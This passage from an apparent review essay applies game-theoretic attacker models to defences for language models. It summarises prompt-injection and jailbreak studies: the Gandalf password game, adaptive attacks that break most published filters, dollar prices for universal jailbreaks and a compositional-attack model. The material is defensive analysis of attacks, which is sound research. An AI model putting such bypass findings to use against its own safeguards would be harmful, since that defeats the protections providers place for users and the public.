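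At that pace, the number of malicious pages would triple in a year. But Google did not publish that number, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archives also leave out most social media. The growth rate is a reason for a defender to update an estimate of p more often, but the defender can't derive the estimate from it.

### How people choose between targets

Field records rarely reveal which options an attacker considered and rejected. Experiments do, because the researchers set the payoffs. One standard model of the results is quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If option i has an expected utility of U_i, the probability of choosing it is

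P(i) = exp(λ × U_i) / (sum over all options j of exp(λ × U_j))

The parameter λ measures how reliably people pick the better option. The table gives the probabilities for three targets worth 3, 2 and 0 points to the attacker.

| λ | Target worth 3 | Target worth 2 | Target worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.55 | 57% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.76 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Very large | 100% | 0% | 0% |

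The two middle values come from *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013), which used the same kind of game as Pita and colleagues, but with guards and gates instead of pirates and doors. Fitting the model to online workers' choices gave λ = 0.55, and fitting it to Pita and colleagues' earlier data gave λ = 0.76.

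They then tested ten defences on each of seven sets of payoffs, with new participants. At least 80 people played each game. Defences based on quantal response did significantly better than the defence against a perfect maximiser in six of the seven sets, and better than maximin in all seven. The quantal response defences also beat the robust strategy of Pita and colleagues in five sets, with no significant difference in the other two. The defences for λ = 0.55 and λ = 0.76 performed about equally well, so an error of that size in λ makes little difference here. The researchers had chosen payoffs that made the models' predictions differ, so the choice of model would probably matter less in a typical game.

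The lead didn't last. A newer robust method, which limits what the defender loses when the attacker makes a mistake, beat quantal response in tests on more than 100 sets of payoffs. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded by changing the attacker's utility. They replaced expected value with a simple weighted sum:

utility of a target = −9.85 × probability of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

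where the penalty is a negative number. They learned the weights from 33 people who played ten games. With these weights, raising the probability of a guard by 10 percentage points deters an attacker as much as lowering the reward by about 2.7 points. The new model's predictions were consistent with people's choices in 51% of 100 test games, compared with 8% for the original.

547 people played 11,102 games. The defence based on the new model significantly outperformed the robust method on 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and lost on one. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the robust method the same utility function and tuned its main parameter, the new defence won only five comparisons and lost three. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better description of what attackers want, which helped both kinds of defence.

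Online workers who risk a few cents may be poor stand-ins for criminals, so Nguyen and colleagues also recruited current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. These recruits chose more rationally than the online workers. The new defence still beat the one designed for perfect maximisers, but its advantage over the robust method was smaller. Like volunteers in crowd-sourced attacks on language models, even these experts had nothing to fear from being caught.

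A more accurate model of attackers does not always lead to a better defence, because some errors in the model have no effect on the defence. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) reused the data from Nguyen and colleagues, which has 30 to 45 recorded attacks per game. It compared the usual approach, which fits the attacker model first and then finds the best defence, with one that trains the model directly to improve the defender's payoff. The second approach did better, except on eight-target games when it had fewer than ten to learn from. Its largest advantage on eight-target games was 33%, when it had 20 training games.

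### What the records leave out

A defender can correct for missed attacks, as in the app store, only if it knows the probability that it detects an attack. If a bank catches 100 frauds and believes this probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, its estimate of the total number of frauds ranges from 111 to 1,000.

Defenders also choose what to publish. A company that has suffered an attack has reason to keep quiet, and one potential participant refused to join the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues because of confidentiality. But a company that sells protection has reason to publicise attacks, so a defender can't assume that published figures are too low.

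Today's attackers may be simple because simple attacks still work. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why it should prioritise adversarial examples when so many common attacks already get past detectors. This is a sensible way to set this year's budget, but if Sophos stopped the common attacks, some attackers would try something else, and their past behaviour would be a poor guide to what they did next. Herley's argument about profits implies that the others would give up if the next method cost more than it earned.

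Berlin also said that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks, not calculating an adversarial example. But once somebody has built such a tool, other people can use it without the builder's skill. Copying is already common on the web, where Khodayari and colleagues found one template for hidden instructions on 1,018 hosts.

Copying makes s hard to interpret. Suppose one expert writes an attack tool and 999 people use it unchanged. Only one attacker in a thousand adapts, so s is 0.001. But if a defender blocks the tool and the expert releases a new version, all thousand attackers change their method within days, and a defence designed for s = 0.001 would stop working.

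### Which parameters a defender can estimate

The attack probability is the easiest to measure when attacks are fairly common. The defender inspects a random sample of all inputs, including those the detector passed. If 50 of 5,000 are attacks, p is about 1%, and probably between 0.8% and 1.3%. If none of 3,000 are, p is probably below 0.1%. These estimates assume that the inspectors can recognise attacks. In the app store, the best defence was the same for any p between 0.13 and 0.33, so even a much smaller sample could be enough.

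Random sampling is impractical for rare attacks. At 8 pages per million, an inspector would have to read about 375,000 pages to find three hidden instructions. The defender has to search for known signs instead, which gives a minimum for p but no maximum.

The attacker's utility is only partly measurable. Stolen goods may have a market price, and a contest can give a rough idea of the effort involved. To reach the same perfect score, one person took 12 days and a team of two took 42 days, which is seven times as many person-days. None of these studies measures c_d, what an attacker loses when caught, so a defender has to guess it and check how much the guess matters. The two estimates of λ, 0.55 and 0.76, are close together, but they apply to points in a game. A bank can't apply them to payoffs in euros, because the size of λ depends on the units of the payoffs and perhaps on how much is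 at stake.

These records are consistent with any value of s between 0 and 1, so the defender has to change the defence to estimate it. Suppose an app store receives 200 malicious apps a month, all of the kind with the top reward, and then starts to flag every app of that kind. If the number of these malicious apps falls to 120 while legitimate submissions stay the same, about 40% of the attackers have probably adapted, by switching to another kind of app or giving up. The true share may be higher, because some developers will take longer than a month to notice the change.

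## How do these assumptions change safeguards for language models?

Language model providers face both prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions, and jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get an answer the provider has forbidden, such as help with a weapon. In both attacks, the attacker writes ordinary language, can often try again within seconds and may see whether the last attempt worked. Attackers can therefore adapt with little effort, and researchers can measure the effect of this adaptation by letting people and programs attack real systems.

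### One score for security and usability

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, proposed a model called D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model). Attackers and legitimate users interact with the system in sessions, each a sequence of prompts and replies, and an attacker can use one reply to improve the next prompt. The model treats the two groups separately. Security is the share of attackers' sessions that never succeed, and usability is the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer chooses the defence with the highest

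score = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usability

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the developer cares about usability. Unlike the λ in quantal response, it does not describe the attacker, so two developers facing identical attackers can reasonably choose different values.

The attack probability, p, does not appear in the score, but it should influence the choice of λ. Suppose a successful attack session costs the developer c_miss and a blocked legitimate session costs c_fa. The expected loss per session is

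p × c_miss × (1 − security) + (1 − p) × c_fa × (1 − usability)

The defence that minimises this loss is also the one with the highest score, provided that

λ / (1 − λ) = [(1 − p) / p] × [c_fa / c_miss]

The right side is the threshold from the rule for fixed attack distributions. If p = 0.001 and a successful attack is as bad as one blocked session, λ should be 0.999. If a successful attack is as bad as 500 blocked sessions, λ should be about 0.67, or about 0.17 if p rises to 0.01. If p = 0.001, a developer who picks λ = 0.5 because it sounds balanced is implicitly assuming that a successful attack is as bad as 999 blocked sessions.

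Here p is the share of sessions that are attacks, not the share of prompts. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, and attackers send 50 prompts per session while other users send five, about 1% of prompts come from attackers.

Attackers may behave differently under each defence, and this adaptation affects the score through security. D-SEC does not include an attacker utility that could be used to predict their behaviour, so the developer needs data from people who attacked the defence in question.

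### A game with 15,402 attackers

Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, provides such data. Players try to make a language model reveal a password. In October and November 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran a randomised version that collected 279,675 prompts in 36,239 sessions from 15,402 players. Each player got a general chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot restricted to one topic, running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4, all of which are now old.

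After two easy levels, players faced three defences in random order. One blocked messages containing forbidden words, one used a second copy of the model to look for malicious behaviour, and one gave the model long instructions about what not to reveal. The last level combined all three.

Everyone who reached the last level had already beaten each defence separately. Only 2.9% of them beat the combined defences on the general chatbot, 6.3% on the summariser and 6.4% on the single-topic chatbot. These percentages may overstate how well the combination works, partly because players who got bored count as defeated attackers. The paper's appendix counts recorded sessions instead, and its success rates range from 0% to 42% depending on the model and task. This difference probably arises because many players who reached the last level never tried it.

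The number of prompts is a better guide to effort. Players who beat the combined defence on the general chatbot needed an average of 42 prompts with GPT-3.5 and 87 with GPT-4, compared with fewer than two with no defence.

The combined defence blocked 1.9% of ordinary prompts with GPT-4 and 11% with GPT-3.5. Pfister and colleagues also wrote 60 legitimate prompts that looked suspicious, such as questions about ciphers or how to protect a password. The defence blocked 26% of these with GPT-4 and 42% with GPT-3.5. A bank's help desk, where people often ask about passwords, might see false alarm rates closer to those for the suspicious-looking prompts.

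The long instructions made the model worse for users even when it did not refuse a prompt, because they shortened its replies and changed their content.

### Which filters to combine

A developer with three filters has to decide which combinations of flags should block a prompt. There are eight combinations and therefore 256 possible rules. To compare the rules, Pfister and colleagues submitted the last prompt from each session to all three filters. They measured usability on the 60 suspicious-looking prompts.

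The table gives their best rule for each λ. The second column converts λ into an attack probability, assuming a successful attack is as bad as 500 blocked sessions.

| λ | Implied p | Best rule | Score of best rule | Score if any flag blocks | Score if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Block everything | 1 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | Block on any flag | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
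| 0.5 | 0.2% | Ignore the word check unless another filter agrees | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.07% | Also ignore the second model when it alone objects | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0% | Block nothing | 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

(The published rule for λ = 0.75 lists one combination twice, so the rest of it is uncertain.)

Each combination of flags serves as x in the rule for fixed attack distributions. As λ rises, the developer needs stronger evidence before blocking, and the word check, which raises many false alarms, is the first filter whose flag alone no longer justifies a block. No filter flagged 16% of the attacks and 62% of the legitimate prompts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.26 for unflagged prompts. If λ is below about 0.2, the developer should block even these prompts, which amounts to closing the service. With the same costs, λ falls that low once p passes about 0.8%.

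The attackers in this comparison are non-adaptive, because they wrote their prompts against one defence and could not revise them after the rule changed. Real attackers would learn that the word check no longer blocks anything by itself, so the looser rules are probably less secure than the comparison suggests.

### Ending suspicious sessions

A defender can also count flags over a whole session. Pfister and colleagues looked at successful attacks whose final prompt got past all the separate filters. In 75% of them, the combined defence would have flagged at least three prompts during the session, so a limit of three flags would have stopped the attack.

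They calculated this afterwards from recorded sessions, so the players could not respond to the limit. Someone who knew about it could stop after two flags and open a new session.

The limit affects some legitimate users much more than others. If false alarms are independent, as the paper assumes, the limit ends fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate ten-prompt sessions with GPT-4 when 1.9% of prompts trigger a flag, but about half of them when 26% do. Three flags are roughly 1,000 times as likely in one of these attacks as in an ordinary session, but only about 1.5 times as likely as in a session of suspicious-looking questions. At p = 0.001, with a successful attack as bad as 500 blocked sessions, the threshold for this ratio is about 2. The developer should therefore end a session with three flags if legitimate sessions are like the ordinary one, but not if they consist of suspicious-looking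 questions.

The assumption that false alarms are independent is also optimistic. A security researcher who triggers one will probably trigger another, so in practice the burden falls heavily on a few people.

### Attackers with time and information

Many developers test their defences against a fixed collection of known attacks, which amounts to assuming s is zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. It used automated searches that improved their attacks in response to feedback, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The table gives the new success rates for the automated attacks.

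| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
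| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

(The figure for Data Sentinel is the accuracy with which the hijacked model performed the attacker's task.)

On a selected subset of these tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, always succeeded.

These rates apply to an attacker who doesn't care how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. An attack success rate of 95% does not mean that 95% of attempts get through. In the attacks on filters, the search also received each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker would rarely see.

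Even a small share of adaptive attackers can account for most successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. If 10% of attackers could match the new search's success rate and the rest used the fixed attacks at that 1% rate, 10.4% of all attackers would succeed, and more than nine in ten of those would be adaptive. The defence would still stop nearly all the attackers using fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

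### Adapting or just trying again?

An attacker who tries many times will sometimes succeed by luck, so a test with many attempts does not necessarily measure adaptation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, separates luck from adaptation. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or reviewing a paper. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and had access to the history of all of them, while the defender started afresh each time.

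| Defender | Attacks succeeding in round 1 | Attacks succeeding by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Luck could explain much of this rise. If every round had an independent 1% chance of success, 14% of attackers would succeed within 15 rounds. A control experiment on three scenarios provides better evidence. With the same number of attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 cases, and those who could not succeeded in none of 36. But Jain and colleagues had designed the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, so the increase may be smaller elsewhere.

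In another experiment on three scenarios, giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds cut the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%. An attacker can remove this advantage by opening a new session for every attempt, unless the provider links sessions by account or payment card.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks word for word. These attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they were designed for and in 12% against the other two models. Attackers who copy a published attack without adapting it can therefore succeed far more often than the 0% to 1% rate for first attempts, at least until the provider blocks the attack.

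Attacks over several turns succeed more often than single prompts against some models and less often against others. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a 2026 report on 15 commercial models, found that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single prompts to 24.7% for longer conversations. The rate fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models, one of which had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15. The two tests ranked the models differently, so a company choosing a model should know which kind of attacker it expects.

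The newest models vary just as widely. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

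### The price of a jailbreak

Success rates don't measure the resources an attack requires. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a measure that scores attacks lower when they need more queries, which reduces the score of one well-known automated attack by 7 to 9 percentage points.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, went further and estimated prices in dollars. Their report for the research organisation FAR.AI, published in July, covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of these fields. For each model, they tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

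| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Average price, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. A price based on random search therefore applies to an attacker with good tools but no judgement. It includes the provider's charges for queries but not the attacker's time or the loss of an account if the provider detects the attack. In the entry condition, it estimates part of k and sets c_d to zero.

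Even among attackers of this kind, the price depends on how they work. An attacker who tries each combination on eight requests before testing it thoroughly would pay a median of $393 across the five fields for Gemini, while one who skips the quick check would pay about $3,300. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried.

The $14,200 for the other two models is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working combinations is probably below three in 1,000, and the bound is the cost of finding one if the share were exactly that. It applies only to combinations of the techniques in the collection.

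Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that search iteratively against the target because running them at this scale would have been too expensive, so their prices describe a non-adaptive attacker. The report notes that iterative attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for the two models with no known price. There was already reason for caution about one of these, Fable 5. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that the US government had restricted access to it in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic had addressed by the time of the tests.

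A universal jailbreak is also reusable, so $278 spread over 1,000 requests comes to about 28 cents each, and someone who copies the jailbreak from a forum pays almost nothing. A higher price may discourage a casual user or send them to a weaker model, but it is unlikely to deter a group seriously trying to build a weapon.

The attacker's gain matters as well as the effort an attack takes. A draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tries to include both. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that each jailbreak is scored from 0 to 3 on each of four measures: how easy it is to find, how easy it is to use, how widely it applies and how much capability the attacker gains. The capability score is 0 if the attacker could do as well with existing tools. This score is close to an attacker utility because it compares the attack with the attacker's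 next-best option.

### When refusing costs nothing

Some game-theoretic models of jailbreaking leave out ordinary users. In Han and Zhu (2025), *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, the attacker gains 1 from a jailbreak, the defender loses 1, and every other outcome is worth 0 to both. Under these payoffs, a model that refuses every request is a perfect defence. Han and Zhu's defence instead searches for dangerous prompts near the current conversation and blocks those. But their payoffs give the defender no reason to keep the blocked region small, which corresponds to λ = 0 in D-SEC.

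*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who disguises a request by combining techniques and a defender who can protect against only a limited number of combinations. In the most pessimistic case, protection against one combination does not help with any other. Suppose there are 20 techniques, the defender can cover 20 combinations and the attacker has a single known goal. The defender can stop every attack that uses one technique. However, there are 190 possible pairs, so attacks that use two techniques succeed 89% of the time, and attacks that use three succeed 98% of the time.

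Evidence from the leaderboard suggests this case is too pessimistic. The techniques that Timm and colleagues collected can form more than 100 million combinations, too many to defend against one by one, yet two models withstood all 1,500 that the team tested. Protection against some combinations evidently carries over to others.

Wu and colleagues recommend misleading the attacker. The system appears to accept some malicious requests but returns harmless, useless answers, so the attacker concentrates on a false weak point where the defender is ready. In their model, the number of combinations then no longer matters. The deception works only if the attacker can't tell a useless answer from a good one, which is doubtful for code that the attacker can run. It could also be worse than a refusal for a legitimate user, who would get a wrong answer without knowing a filter was responsible.

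### Which defence for which attacker

The table matches each kind of attacker with a suitable defence. The percentages come from Gandalf's combined defence with GPT-4.

| Expected attacker | Suitable defence | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known attacks | Filters tuned to those attacks | Blocks 1.9% of ordinary prompts and 26% of suspicious-looking ones |
| Keeps trying in one session | Ending the session after three flags | Ends under 0.1% of ordinary ten-prompt sessions and about half of suspicious-looking ones |
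| Starts a new session each time | Memory that links sessions | Less privacy, and old false alarms count against the user |
| Has unlimited time and skill | A product that can do less | Loss of every use outside the permitted task |

Limiting an application to a narrow task has some support as a defence from Gandalf, where players using GPT-4 solved an average of 1.73 levels with the general chatbot, 1.37 with the single-topic one and 1.28 with the summariser. This defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it doesn't suit a company that wants to sell a general assistant.

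Published tests often obscure the burden on users because they measure attacks and false alarms separately. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a similar harmless one, so a model cannot do well on both by refusing everything. The harmless prompts resemble the suspicious-looking ones in Gandalf, but a provider would still need to sample its own traffic to know how many of its users write such prompts.

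Whether the adaptive share affects the decision depends on p. Suppose a filter stops 99% of non-adaptive attackers, 5% of adaptive ones, and 2% of legitimate sessions. If a successful attack is as bad as 500 blocked sessions, the filter is worth using when

p × [0.99 × (1 − s) + 0.05 × s] × 500 > (1 − p) × 0.02

At p = 0.001, this holds for every value of s, so the provider should install the filter even if every attacker adapts. At p = 0.0001, it holds only if s is below about 63%. Above that, the filter still stops some attacks, but it prevents less harm than it causes legitimate users.
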